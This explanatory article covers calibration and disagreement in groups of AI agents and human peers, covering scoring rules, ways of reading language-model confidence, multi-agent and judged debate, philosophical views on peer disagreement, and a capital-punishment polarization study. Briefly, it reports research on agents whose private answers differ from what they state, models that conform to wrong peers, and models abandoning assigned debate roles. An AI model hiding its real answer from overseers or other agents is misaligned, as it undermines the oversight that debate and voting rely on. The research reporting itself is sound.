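# Disagreement and calibration in groups of AI agents

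## What calibration is and what kinds of disagreement there are

Calibration is the match between how confident a reasoner is and how often that reasoner is right. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives an 80% chance to each of 100 events, about 80 of them happen. One of the standard measures, the Brier score, originated in weather forecasting in 1950. Researchers in other fields, including AI, later adopted it.

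Disagreement matters for calibration because it is a sign that somebody is wrong. Someone who learns that an equally competent colleague reached the opposite answer has reason to be less sure. Yet an argument can also leave both sides more convinced than before, so disagreement may help calibration or harm it. This has become a practical issue for AI because developers now run language models, the systems that produce text for chatbots, as agents that carry out long tasks and often work in groups. In multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. In judged debate, two models argue for opposite answers before a judge, and some researchers hope that people can use this to supervise AI systems whose work they could not check unaided.

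Many experiments on groups of AI agents measure only accuracy, the share of answers that are right, but accuracy can rise while calibration gets worse.

### Scoring confidence

Suppose an agent answers n questions. It attaches a confidence c, between 0 and 1, to each answer, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The agent is perfectly calibrated if, among all the answers to which it gives confidence p, a share p are right:

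Pr(y = 1 | c = p) = p, for every p that the agent uses.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this ideal. The analyst sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) gives the formula as

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|,

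where |Bₘ| is the number of answers in bin m, acc their accuracy and conf their average confidence. Zero is perfect. The choice of bins is somewhat arbitrary, and Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, warn that it can change which of two methods looks better.

An agent that knows its long-run accuracy can be perfectly calibrated by attaching that one number to every answer. Nobody could use its confidence to tell the good answers from the bad. What such an agent lacks is discrimination: how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its overall level. The usual measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one:

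AUROC = Pr(cᵢ > cⱼ | yᵢ = 1, yⱼ = 0), with ties counting half.

A value of 0.5 means that confidence carries no information about which answers are right, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

The Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, responds to both properties:

Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)².

Lower is better, and an agent gets its best expected score only by reporting its true probability of being right. Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, sets out the standard split of the score into uncertainty, resolution and calibration (which forecasters call reliability). Group the answers by stated confidence, so that group k has nₖ answers with confidence cₖ, of which a share aₖ are right, and let a be the overall accuracy. Then

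Brier = a(1 − a) − (1/n) Σₖ nₖ(aₖ − a)² + (1/n) Σₖ nₖ(cₖ − aₖ)².

The term a(1 − a) is the uncertainty, which is largest when the agent is right half the time. The formula subtracts resolution, which is large when accuracy differs a lot between confidence levels. The last term is the calibration error, with the gaps between confidence and accuracy squared.

Suppose an agent states 90% on every question and is right 70% of the time. It loses (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 on each right answer and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 on each wrong one, for an average loss of 0.25. If it had stated 70% every time, its average loss would have been 0.21. Suppose that after a discussion, the agent is right 75% of the time and states 98%. Its accuracy has risen five points, but the gap between its confidence and accuracy has grown from 20 points to 23.

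Its Brier score still improved, from 0.25 to 0.240. In weather forecasting, the uncertainty term depends only on the weather, so forecasters can't change it. When an agent rates its own answers, the term depends on the agent's accuracy, and here it fell by more than the calibration error rose. So a better Brier score after a debate does not by itself show better calibration. The table adds two agents that vary their confidence. Both answer 90% of the questions correctly in the easy half and 50% in the hard half.

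| Agent | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier = uncertainty − resolution + calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States 90% always | 70% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.25 = 0.21 − 0 + 0.04 |
| States 70% always | 70% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 = 0.21 − 0 + 0 |
| States 98% always, after discussion | 75% | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.240 = 0.1875 − 0 + 0.0529 |
| States 90% on the easy half, 50% on the hard half | 70% | 0 | 0.74 | 0.17 = 0.21 − 0.04 + 0 |
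| States 50% on the easy half, 90% on the hard half | 70% | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.33 = 0.21 − 0.04 + 0.16 |

The agent in the bottom row is less accurate when it is more confident, yet its resolution equals that of the agent above it. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) explains that resolution measures how much accuracy varies with confidence but not the direction, so it is no substitute for a measure of ranking such as AUROC. Overconfidence is often calculated by subtracting average accuracy from average confidence, and the same agent shows the weakness of this shortcut. Its average confidence and average accuracy are both 70%, so the difference is zero, even though its confidence is off by 40 points on every question.

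### Reading a language model's confidence

Human forecasters write down their probabilities, but researchers can get a language model's probability in three ways, and the results can differ a good deal.

Researchers can ask a model how confident it is. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) describes a typical procedure, in which the model receives the question again with its own answer and replies with a score from 0 to 100. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), debating models privately bet from 0 to 100 after each speech on their chance of winning, not on the truth of what they argued. Asking takes little effort and works with commercial models that give users access only to their text. However, Lin and colleagues report that models tend to give high, round numbers.

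A second source is the probabilities a model uses to generate text. The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Researchers with access to these probabilities can average them over the tokens in the answer. In a variant called P(True), they show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and take the probability it assigns to "True".

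Token probabilities depend heavily on the text that comes before the answer, although they look more objective than a stated number. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, released between 2024 and 2026, on four sets of questions, changing the preceding text while keeping each model's answers fixed. The answers' average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. Of the 20 combinations of model and question set, 18 looked underconfident with the bare question, and all 20 looked overconfident with the original prompt. In 8 of the 20, changing the text reversed whether stated or token confidence was better calibrated. Discrimination also rose, from an AUROC of 0.568 to 0.757, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence. Four larger models, of up to 72 billion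 parameters, showed the same shift.

Researchers can also put the same question to a model many times and measure the share of samples that give the most common answer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, audited this practice using runs by 53 participants in a graduate computer science course, who sampled each question 50 times from models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family of April 2025. On one of the two tests, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each called GPQA Diamond, the largest model, GPT-4.1, gave its most common answer in 89% of samples on average, and that answer was wrong 52% of the time. When at least 80% of the samples agreed, it was wrong only slightly less often, in 48% of cases. At the same level of agreement, the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, prompted to reason step by step, was wrong in 28% of cases.

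Newer models answer far more of these questions correctly, so the 48% describes GPT-4.1, not current frontier models. The pattern may well hold for newer models, though. In an exploratory check on Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, Ding again found the strongest model overconfident by this measure. Agreement is also not a probability, since even random guesses among four options agree about a quarter of the time.

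Ding compared all three measures of confidence for GPT-4.1 mini on 50 GPQA questions. The expected calibration error was 0.30 for agreement, 0.32 for stated confidence and 0.39 for P(True), but 50 questions are too few to establish that the measures differ. A finding that a certain kind of debate makes models overconfident by one measure may therefore not hold for another.

### Found and assigned disagreement

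Disagreement is found when the parties reach different answers on their own, and assigned when somebody tells them which side to argue, as with a devil's advocate in a meeting or the two models in a standard judged debate.

When agents reach different answers on their own, an observer can infer that at least one of them is wrong and that the question is probably harder than a confident answer would suggest. Agents assigned to opposing sides disagree on every question, easy or hard, so an observer can learn only from their arguments.

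In two experiments with people, real disagreement worked better than a devil's advocate. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a real minority with three kinds of devil's advocate, one known to hold the view they argued for, one known to disagree with it, and one whose own view was unknown. The real minority led to more and better solutions than all three. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports an experiment with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups whose members really preferred different options were less likely to look only for information that supported their preferred option, and a devil's advocate did less to prevent this bias. Confidence explained part of the effect, which makes the study more relevant to calibration than most, but it measured how people searched for information. Neither experiment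 tested whether people's confidence matched their accuracy.

Language models complicate the distinction because they do not always keep to an assigned side. *When Roles Fail* (2026) describes systems that analyse political statements, in which one model is assigned to read a statement charitably and another to criticise it. A single contradicting fact could be enough to make the charitable model leave its role. Mistral Large then tended to abandon the role, while Claude Sonnet tended to argue the opposite side. In such cases, a designer who counts on two opposing views may get the same view from both models.

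Some designs mix chosen and assigned positions. In the "open debate" of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), one debater defends the answer it concluded was right, and the opponent is assigned the other. The paper suggests a version in which both debaters choose freely and may pick the same side, so a disagreement between them would again be evidence.

### Disagreement before and after an exchange

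Two agents may disagree before they talk and agree afterwards. The transcript looks the same whether one of them was persuaded or merely gave way.

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, separated agents' stated answers from their private ones by querying each agent twice per round on the same input. One query produced the statement that the other agents would see. The other asked for the agent's answer in isolation and told it that nobody would see the reply. Disagreement can then exist before the exchange, go unspoken during it, or remain open after it. The researchers do not claim that the private answer is what a model really believes, only that the two answers can differ. In their tests, which included older models such as GPT-4o mini (2024) and newer ones such as Gemini 3.8 Flash (2026), discussion added less accuracy over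 a simple vote when more agents withheld dissent. They did not measure calibration.

*Silent Dissent* (2026) looks for hidden disagreement in a model's activations, the internal numbers from which it computes its output. Each agent first completed a statement that depended on an unstated intermediate fact. Scripted peers then unanimously asserted a wrong answer. In three of the four models tested, agents that gave in still represented their original intermediate fact in their activations.

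The timing of agreement matters for calibration because it affects how much evidence the agreement provides. Suppose three agents are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, with neither answer favoured in advance. If they answer independently and all say yes, each vote multiplies the odds by 7/3, giving combined odds of about 12.7 to 1, or a probability of 93%. If two of them copied the third, the probability is still 70%. Lin and colleagues state the general rule that each independent vote adds evidence, while any number of perfectly correlated votes count as one. Disagreement that survives an exchange is also informative, because the agents kept their answers despite any pressure to agree, though it may also mean that they ignored each other.

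### Whose calibration is at stake

Studies of disagreement measure the confidence of three different parties: the single agent, the group as a whole, and an outside judge.

Calibration matters to people overseeing a single AI agent because they can use its confidence to decide which outputs to check, or when to stop the agent and ask a person. Even when the agent is well calibrated, they also need to consider how easily an error can be undone. Lin and colleagues give the example of an agent that may be about to open the wrong file or email the wrong recipient. The risk of error can be the same in both cases, but opening the wrong file is easier to undo.

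The overseer of a team of agents often sees only a combined answer, perhaps with the share of agents that voted for it. Companies already use panels of models to evaluate other AI systems, and Ding objects that these panels treat agreement as a sign of correctness. A group can be miscalibrated even when each member is calibrated. If the three agents above answer independently, agree, and report their average confidence of 70%, the group is underconfident, because it is right 93% of the time. If they copied one another and report 93%, the group is overconfident by 23 points, because it is right only 70% of the time.

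An outside judge, human or AI, hears the arguments and decides. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) measured the confidence of human judges before and after they heard AI systems argue. With two opposing debaters, the judges' Brier score improved from 0.272 to 0.231. With consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge may question it, the score worsened from 0.266 to 0.335. A judge who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so judges were slightly worse than that before the debate and slightly better after it. The Brier score reflects both accuracy and calibration, so some of the change may come from accuracy, but the judges who heard a consultant were also markedly overconfident when they felt most sure. An overseer with that overconfidence is likely to approve a wrong answer without asking for another check.

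## Two equally good reasoners disagree: what each should believe

Philosophers usually study disagreement through small cases in which neither side has an advantage. In one by David Christensen, five friends agree to add a 20% tip to a restaurant bill and split the total evenly. One does the sum in their head and becomes highly confident that each person owes $43. Another, who is just as good at arithmetic, is just as confident that the answer is $45. In another familiar case, two people with equally good eyesight watch the finish of a very close horse race, and one sees horse A win while the other sees horse B win. The two people who disagree in each case are epistemic peers, meaning they have about the same evidence and are about equally reliable on the question.

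If two people answer a long series of yes-or-no questions and are right equally often, each is right on half of the questions they disagree about. Exactly one of them is right in each disagreement, and the questions they agree on add the same number of right answers to both totals, so the remaining right answers must be split equally. Someone who stays 80% confident through all of those disagreements is therefore overconfident by 30 points. When a question has more than two possible answers, as in the restaurant bill example, both people may be wrong, so each is right in at most half of the disagreements.

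That is an average over many disagreements. Much of the philosophical debate is about whether a person can do better in a particular case by looking at the evidence again.

### The equal weight view

On the equal weight view, which Christensen, Adam Elga and Richard Feldman have each defended in some form, a person should give a peer's opinion the same weight as their own. The diner should become about as confident in $45 as in $43. Kelly (2011), who argues against the view in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, illustrates it with an agnostic whose credence that God exists is 0.5 and an atheist whose credence is 0.1. On the equal weight view, both should move to 0.3.

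The view seems almost obvious for measuring instruments. If two equally reliable thermometers read 68 and 72 degrees, nobody should trust the 68 just because it came from their own thermometer. Feldman argues that peers are in the same position, since each can see that the other is as sensible and careful and has reviewed the same information. Elga adds that if you were entitled to be 70% confident that a peer is the mistaken one whenever you disagree, then after many disagreements you could conclude from this supposed track record that you are the better judge, although nobody had checked a single answer. This is the counting argument again, with a stated confidence of 70% when the peer is the mistaken one in only 50% of disagreements.

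The view depends on an independence requirement, which Christensen in particular has defended. A person must judge how likely a peer is to be right without relying on the disputed reasoning. Otherwise the diner could argue that the share is $43, so the friend who said $45 made a mistake and deserves no weight. People who distrust an opponent often reason this way. The requirement still lets the diner discount a friend who was drunk or distracted. It can also let the diner ignore an absurd answer, as almost everyone agrees the diner may do if the friend says each person owes $450, which is more than the whole bill. According to Elga, this is because the diner would have said in advance that anyone who got such a figure had probably made a mistake.

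Kelly's main objection to the equal weight view is that the original evidence stops mattering once peers compare credences. Suppose two people study the same evidence, which makes a claim unlikely. One misreads it and arrives at a credence of 0.8, while the other reads it correctly and arrives at 0.2. On the equal weight view, both should move to 0.5, so the person who read the evidence correctly must revise as much as the person who misread it. In a worse case, the evidence supports 0.3, but both people misread it and arrive at 0.7 and 0.9. On this view, the reasonable credence for both is then their average, 0.8.

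A defender of splitting the difference might reply that it is necessary for a reasonable opinion but not sufficient, so people who began with a mistake remain unreasonable. Kelly answers that two people who have compared notes now have the same evidence and the same credence, so it would be odd to call only one of them reasonable. A better reply is that the rule is for people who cannot tell from their own point of view which of them has misread the evidence. Calibration is a property of many judgements together. If two peers are generally reliable, they seldom both make the same large mistake, so a rule that fails badly when they do can still have a good record.

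### Steadfast views

On a steadfast view, a person may sometimes keep their original credence, or stay close to it, after learning that a peer disagrees. One defence is that the same evidence often permits more than one reasonable credence. Kelly imagines someone with a credence of 0.7 who meets a peer with a slightly lower one. Each had already accepted that the other's credence would be a reasonable response to the evidence they share, so neither seems to have learned anything that calls for a change.

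Opponents can avoid this conclusion by accepting the uniqueness thesis, that a body of evidence supports exactly one credence in a given claim. For Bayesians, who treat belief as probability and update it by Bayes' rule, the thesis implies that only one set of starting probabilities is rational, which Kelly notes even strict Bayesians tend to reject. But the defence that evidence permits more than one reasonable credence works best for small differences, because if 0.8 and 0.2 are both reasonable responses to the same evidence, the evidence barely constrains belief.

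Another defence applies only to the person who has in fact read the evidence correctly. Kelly argued in an earlier paper (2005) that a peer's opinion mainly tells you what the evidence supports. If you already have all that evidence, counting the opinion too would count the evidence twice.

Kelly later gave this up because of cases like the following. A mathematician working alone finds a sound proof of a famous conjecture and shows it to colleagues one at a time, making sure that they do not influence each other. Every one of them declares it unsound. The mathematician would be unreasonable to remain practically certain. And if the whole profession's verdict should lower the mathematician's confidence, the first colleague's verdict should lower it a little, since otherwise the mathematician could dismiss each of them in turn. A steadfast philosopher can reply that a sound proof is still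 extremely strong evidence, and that one colleague's failure to follow it should not count for as much. Kelly agrees, and the total evidence view keeps this point.

### The total evidence view

Kelly's own view is that a reasonable credence depends on both the original evidence and what the peers concluded from it. Their opinions are higher-order evidence, which is evidence about whether someone has reasoned well. Kelly compares this to drunkenness, where people who know they are drunk should be less sure of their conclusions even if they happen to have reasoned perfectly.

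Suppose the evidence strongly favours a claim, but one peer believes it and another disbelieves it with equal confidence. Their opinions become part of the evidence and together favour neither side, so the reasonable credence moves towards 0.5 without reaching it. As more peers give independent opinions, those opinions count for more and the original evidence for less. With enough peers, the view gives nearly the same results as equal weight.

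The view also explains the cases that seemed to favour its rival. Each spectator at the race had a different visual experience, and once they tell each other what they saw, their combined evidence favours neither horse. The diner may ignore the answer of $450 because the size of the bill is overwhelming evidence against it.

The main objection to the total evidence view is that people who have misread the evidence do not know it, so each side will think the evidence favours them. Elga's argument about track records is also meant to rule out this view. Kelly replies that the argument assumes a fixed policy, such as always being 70% confident that the peer is wrong, whereas on the total evidence view people should sometimes conclude that they made the mistake themselves. Kelly also rejects the independence requirement as too strong. Someone who attends a seminar for a term and finds another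 member's arguments consistently weak may reasonably stop regarding that member as a peer, even though the only grounds for doing so are the disputed arguments. But Kelly concedes that a dogmatist who fails to see the merit in those arguments could have the same experience.

The equal weight view is easier to test for calibration, because any two people can compute the probability it recommends and a researcher can check that number against outcomes. The total evidence view gives a number only to someone who already knows what the evidence supports, and two people who are both trying to follow it may both stay close to where they started.

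Another objection to conciliation is that it defeats itself. Philosophers disagree about how to respond to disagreement, so a follower of the equal weight view who meets a steadfast peer should become less sure of the view, and after enough such meetings should stop following it. Elga replied in 2010 that a conciliatory rule should exempt disputes about the rule itself. Although the exemption looks arbitrary, Elga argued that every basic rule for forming beliefs needs one, because a rule that sometimes recommends a rival gives incompatible instructions. Christensen makes no such exemption, and accepts that someone who applies the rule even to itself will sometimes have to fall short of one rational ideal or another. The objection has little bearing on calibration, because whether people who split the difference are right as often as they expect does not depend on whether they can defend the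 rule against every critic.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

The peers that philosophers discuss share their evidence, but in 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved a theorem about people whose evidence differs. Suppose two people start with the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before either has learned anything, and each then receives private information and updates by Bayes' rule. If their resulting credences in a claim are common knowledge, those credences are equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's credence, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

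The proof starts with the set of all possibilities that their common knowledge leaves open, and divides it according to what the first person might privately know. Because the first person's credence is common knowledge, it must be the same number, q₁, in every part. The prior probability of the claim within the whole set is an average over the parts, so it is also q₁. Dividing the same set by what the other person might know shows that this probability is q₂, so q₁ = q₂.

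A small example shows how talking can produce this agreement. Somebody draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and Ann and Bob each estimate the probability that it is a 1 or a 4. Ann learns only whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Bob learns only whether it is the 4. The card is the 1, so Ann's credence is 1/2, and Bob, who has ruled out only the 4, has a credence of 1/3.

Bob announces 1/3. Ann already knew that the card was not the 4, so she stays at 1/2 and says so. Bob can now rule out the 3, because if the card were the 3, Ann would have known only that it was 3 or 4. His announcement would then have ruled out the 4, and her credence would have dropped to zero. The card must therefore be 1 or 2, so Bob moves to 1/2. Neither of them mentioned their evidence. If the shared prior matches the real frequencies, every credence in such a conversation is calibrated, and the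 exchange only adds information.

Real reasoners do not meet these conditions. They start from different priors, and they may doubt each other's honesty or competence, in which case a stated credence does not become common knowledge. They also cannot do the updating. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, calculate that to update exactly on two peers' credences about just two propositions, a person would need a probability for each of more than 300,000 combinations, even if the peers used only multiples of 0.1.

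Even when the theorem applies, two reasoners can agree on a credence that ignores some of their combined evidence. Suppose two coins are tossed, Ann sees one and Bob sees the other, and they want to know whether the coins match. Each has a credence of 1/2, and neither learns anything from hearing the other's, so they stay at 1/2 however often they exchange credences. If they had told each other what they saw, both would have been certain of the answer.

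### Averaging and multiplying credences

People therefore need a simpler rule for responding to a peer's credence. The obvious one is to average. If both start from a prior of 0.5 and one arrives at 0.8 and the other at 0.3, the average is 0.55. Easwaran and colleagues defend a multiplicative rule that they call upco, short for "updating on the credences of others". If the two credences are p and q, both people move to

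pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

For credences of 0.8 and 0.3, this is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63. The rule is simpler with odds, which are just multiplied. A credence of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1, and 0.3 is odds of 3 to 7, so the product is 12 to 7. The result is above the average because 0.8 is stronger evidence for the claim than 0.3 is against it.

| Two credences | Average | Upco |
|---|---|---|
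| 0.8 and 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 and 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 0.97 and 0.96 | 0.965 | 0.999 |

The rules differ most strikingly when both peers favor the same answer. Two credences of 0.8 average to 0.8, as if the other person's agreement were no evidence, while upco gives 0.94. Easwaran and colleagues call it synergy when the new credence lies outside the range of the original ones. The bottom row of the table is Christensen's example. A doctor is 97% confident about the right dose of a drug and asks an equally qualified colleague, who is independently 96% confident in the same dose. Averaging would make the doctor slightly less confident, even though the colleague has confirmed the answer.

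Upco also gives both opinions equal weight, since swapping the two credences doesn't change the result. Philosophers who equated equal weight with averaging may have been misled by their favourite examples, in which one person is as confident of a claim as the other is of its opposite, so both rules give the same result.

The upco formula comes from Bayes' rule. A person who learns a peer's credence q should multiply their own odds by the probability that the peer would report q if the claim were true, divided by the probability that the peer would report q if it were false. Upco is correct when this ratio is q/(1 − q). A calibrated peer meets this condition if half of all the claims in question are true. Of every 100 claims to which the peer gives 0.8, 80 are true and 20 are false, so the peer is four times as likely to report 0.8 for a true claim as for a false one. An overconfident peer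 does not meet the condition, and someone who applies upco to that peer's credences takes on the overconfidence.

Another defect of averaging is that the result depends on the order of meetings. If someone with a credence of 0.3 meets a peer with 0.5 and then one with 0.8, averaging each time, they end at 0.6. In the reverse order, they end at 0.525. Upco gives 0.63 either way. Pettigrew and Weisberg show in *Jeffrey Pooling* that when a revised credence also changes a person's opinions on other matters in the standard way, upco is the only one of the usual rules for which the order makes no difference.

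### Why agreement needs independent evidence

Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024) show in *Updating on the evidence of others* that, for opinions about objective chances, such as the bias of a coin, applying upco has the same effect as adding the other person's evidence to one's own, even if the other person never reveals that evidence.

Suppose a coin is biased two to one, either towards heads or towards tails, and both are equally likely at first. Ann tosses it twice and sees two heads. Each head doubles the odds that the bias is towards heads, so her odds are 4 to 1 and her credence is 0.8. Bob tosses the same coin twice more, sees two heads, and also arrives at 0.8. Together they have seen four heads, which gives odds of 16 to 1, or a credence of about 0.94. Upco gives the same answer by multiplying their odds. But if Ann and Bob had watched the same two tosses, there would be only two heads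 to count, and 0.8 would be right. They would both report 0.8 in either case, so nobody can tell from their credences alone whether to multiply the odds.

Easwaran and colleagues assume the same kind of independence: once we know whether the claim is true, one peer's report gives no further evidence about the other's. They also suggest corrections for cases where this fails. Three friends in Southern California may each be 80% confident that Saturday will be sunny because it is sunny there 80% of the time. Multiplying their odds would give more than 98%, so they should treat 80% as the neutral starting point instead of 50%, and stay at 80%. Peers who have already talked to each other need a different correction. If two people with credences of 0.6 combine them by upco, both arrive at 0.69. A third person with a credence of 0.8 should end at 0.90 after hearing from them. If she treats their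 revised credences as independent, she ends at 0.95, because she has counted each original opinion twice.

Kelly borrows an example about philosophers from G. A. Cohen. Nearly all the Oxford-trained philosophers of Cohen's generation believed there was an important distinction between truths that hold by meaning alone and truths that depend on facts, while most of those trained at Harvard rejected it. Cohen could not believe this was an accident. Students who take a belief from their teacher add no evidence beyond the teacher's own opinion, however many of them there are.

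However, people who share all their data can still make independent errors. The diners looked at the same bill, but one person's slip in mental arithmetic does not make the other's more likely. If both get $43, they should be much more confident than either was alone. Agreement between weather forecasters who read the same data also justifies more confidence, but only up to a limit. Easwaran and colleagues imagine two who both arrive at a 55% chance of rain. Each is 75% sure that the data support a 60% chance and thinks that otherwise they support 40%. Their agreement is evidence that they have read the data correctly, but it adds no information about the weather beyond what is in the data. Both should move to 58%, and no number of further forecasters could take them past 60%.

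When reasoners' judgments are fully independent, the evidence grows quickly as more of them agree. Suppose every member of a jury is right 80% of the time. A unanimous jury of ten then provides the same evidence as a vote of 1,010 to 1,000, because only the margin of ten votes matters. But if each juror has a credence of 0.8 in their own verdict, averaging the larger jury's credences gives barely over 50% for the majority verdict.

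### Why averages of calibrated forecasts are underconfident

The statisticians Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) reached a similar conclusion about averaging in *Combining probability forecasts*. They proved that any weighted average that gives weight to at least two different calibrated forecasts is miscalibrated. The average also lacks sharpness, meaning it stays too close to the middle.

Suppose two people are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, make their mistakes independently, and always have a credence of 0.8 in their own answer. Both are perfectly calibrated. They are both right on 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68% and are right on 94% of those. They disagree on the other 32%. Averaging their credences gives 50% when they disagree, which is correct, and 80% when they agree, which is 14 points too low.

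Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, worked out how much averaging improves the score for a large family of scoring rules that includes the Brier score. The Brier score of the averaged forecast is better than the members' mean score by exactly D, the average squared distance between the individual forecasts and their average. In the example, D is 0.029, so averaging improves the score from 0.160 to 0.131.

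The averaged forecast is still underconfident, because it scores better than its own probabilities imply. If those probabilities were correct, the expected Brier score would be 0.189, and the actual score is 0.058 better. Krüger proves that this gap is always twice D when each member's own score is, on average, what that member should expect. The gap is twice D because disagreement both pulls the average towards the middle and makes it more accurate. In the example, all the underconfidence is on the questions where the two people agree. People who never disagreed would have a calibrated average.

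Ranjan and Gneiting therefore recommend recalibrating an average by fitting a curve that adjusts it. But the defect can be useful when forecasters are overconfident. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, point out that averaging tends to spread forecasts out, which helps explain its practical success with such forecasters. In theory, they write, the best method is to combine the information behind the forecasts. This is seldom possible, because there is too much data, companies keep it confidential, or experts cannot say what their opinions are based on. When reasoners exchange arguments, they are trying to combine some of this information.

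### Calibration after agreement and after disagreement

The same two people can serve to compare the rules. The percentages in the table are each person's final confidence in their original answer.

| Rule | After agreement (right 94% of the time) | After disagreement (right 50% of the time) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep one's own credence | 80% | 80% | 0.160 |
| Average | 80% | 50% | 0.131 |
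| Upco | 94% | 50% | 0.118 |

Reasoners who always stand firm at 80% confidence are 14 points underconfident when they agree and 30 points overconfident when they disagree. These errors cancel out in an overall test, because the reasoners are right 80% of the time, so a study has to score agreements and disagreements separately to find them. Averaging corrects the error after disagreement, and upco corrects both errors.

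Upco loses its advantage if the errors are not independent. If one person copies the other, upco's 94% is 14 points too high. Between these extremes, the right confidence after agreement depends on how often the two disagree. For two people who are each right with probability p and who disagree on a share d of yes-or-no questions, it is

(p − d/2) / (1 − d).

If p is 0.8 and the two reasoners' errors are independent, d is 0.32 and an answer they agree on has a 94% chance of being right. If they disagree only half as often, that chance is 86%. So an observer who knows how accurate two reasoners are and how often they disagree can calculate how likely they are to be right when they agree. Researchers have since measured how often language models disagree.

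Overconfidence can also make upco slightly worse calibrated than averaging. Suppose the two people still make independent mistakes and are right 80% of the time, but state 90% confidence. When they agree, they are right about 94% of the time. Averaging gives 90%, about four points too low, while upco gives almost 99%, about five points too high. When equally confident peers disagree, all these rules except standing firm give 50%, however overconfident the peers are.

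The total evidence view has no fixed number to add to the table, because its prediction depends on whether people who disagree can find out which of them made the mistake. If two people can identify the wrong answer 70% of the time by going over their reasoning together, both should end up 70% confident in the same answer, and they will be more accurate than people who stop at 50%. If each merely finds their own reasoning more convincing, both will state 70% confidence in their own answer and be right half the time.

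## The capital punishment experiment: when disagreement strengthens both sides

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) reported in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* that people on opposite sides of the death penalty debate both became surer of their views after reading the same evidence. The psychologists attributed this to biased assimilation, their term for people's tendency to accept evidence for their own side at face value and look hard for faults in evidence against it. Two people who read the same mixed evidence can then each conclude that it supports them, so their views move further apart instead of converging as they would under conciliation. Since they cannot both be right, at least one of them becomes more confident of something false.

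### What the students read and reported

The researchers surveyed 151 undergraduates at Stanford University and picked 48 with strong, consistent views, half in favour of capital punishment and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that capital punishment deters murder and the other that it does not. One study compared murder rates before and after states adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The researchers varied the order of the studies and which method was paired with which finding.

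The students first read a card that gave one study's result and nothing else. They rated, on scales from −8 to 8, how much it had changed their attitude to capital punishment and their belief that it deters murder. They then read about the study's methods and the criticisms of it, rated how well the researchers had conducted it and how convincing it was, and rated the change in their views again. Then they did the same for the other study.

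After reading only the results, both groups moved in the direction of the evidence. The study that found a deterrent effect moved supporters 1.3 points and opponents 0.4 points towards capital punishment, while the study that found no effect moved supporters 0.7 points and opponents 0.9 points away from it. The groups split after they read the details and criticisms of the studies. Opponents reported that the study that found a deterrent effect had left them 0.9 points more opposed, and supporters reported that the study that found no effect had left them 0.7 points more in favour. Over both studies, supporters reported moving 1.5 points towards capital punishment and opponents 1.7 points away from it.

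The experiment measured attitudes and beliefs, not accuracy or calibration. Because the researchers had made up the evidence, there was no correct level of confidence to compare the students' confidence with. The experiment also tested how people respond to conflicting evidence, not how they respond to each other, because the students never argued with an opponent.

### Reported change and measured change

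In 2014, the political scientists Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock repeated the procedure online with 118 people. They found the same pattern, with larger reported changes (Guess and Coppock 2018, online appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*).

| Average rating, from −8 to 8 | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, 2014 | Opponents, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
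| Quality of the study favouring deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −0.6 |
| Quality of the study against deterrence | −1.6 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Reported change in attitude | 1.5 | −1.7 | 2.6 | −3.1 |
| Reported change in belief about deterrence | 1.4 | −1.8 | 2.8 | −3.5 |

Critics therefore accept that the result replicates but doubt that it shows polarization, because people's reports of how much their attitudes changed may not match measurements taken before and after. A supporter of capital punishment who has just found fault with an opposing study may report becoming more supportive, yet choose the same point on the scale as before. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) observed polarization on capital punishment when they asked people how their attitudes had changed. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured attitudes before and after has found polarization.

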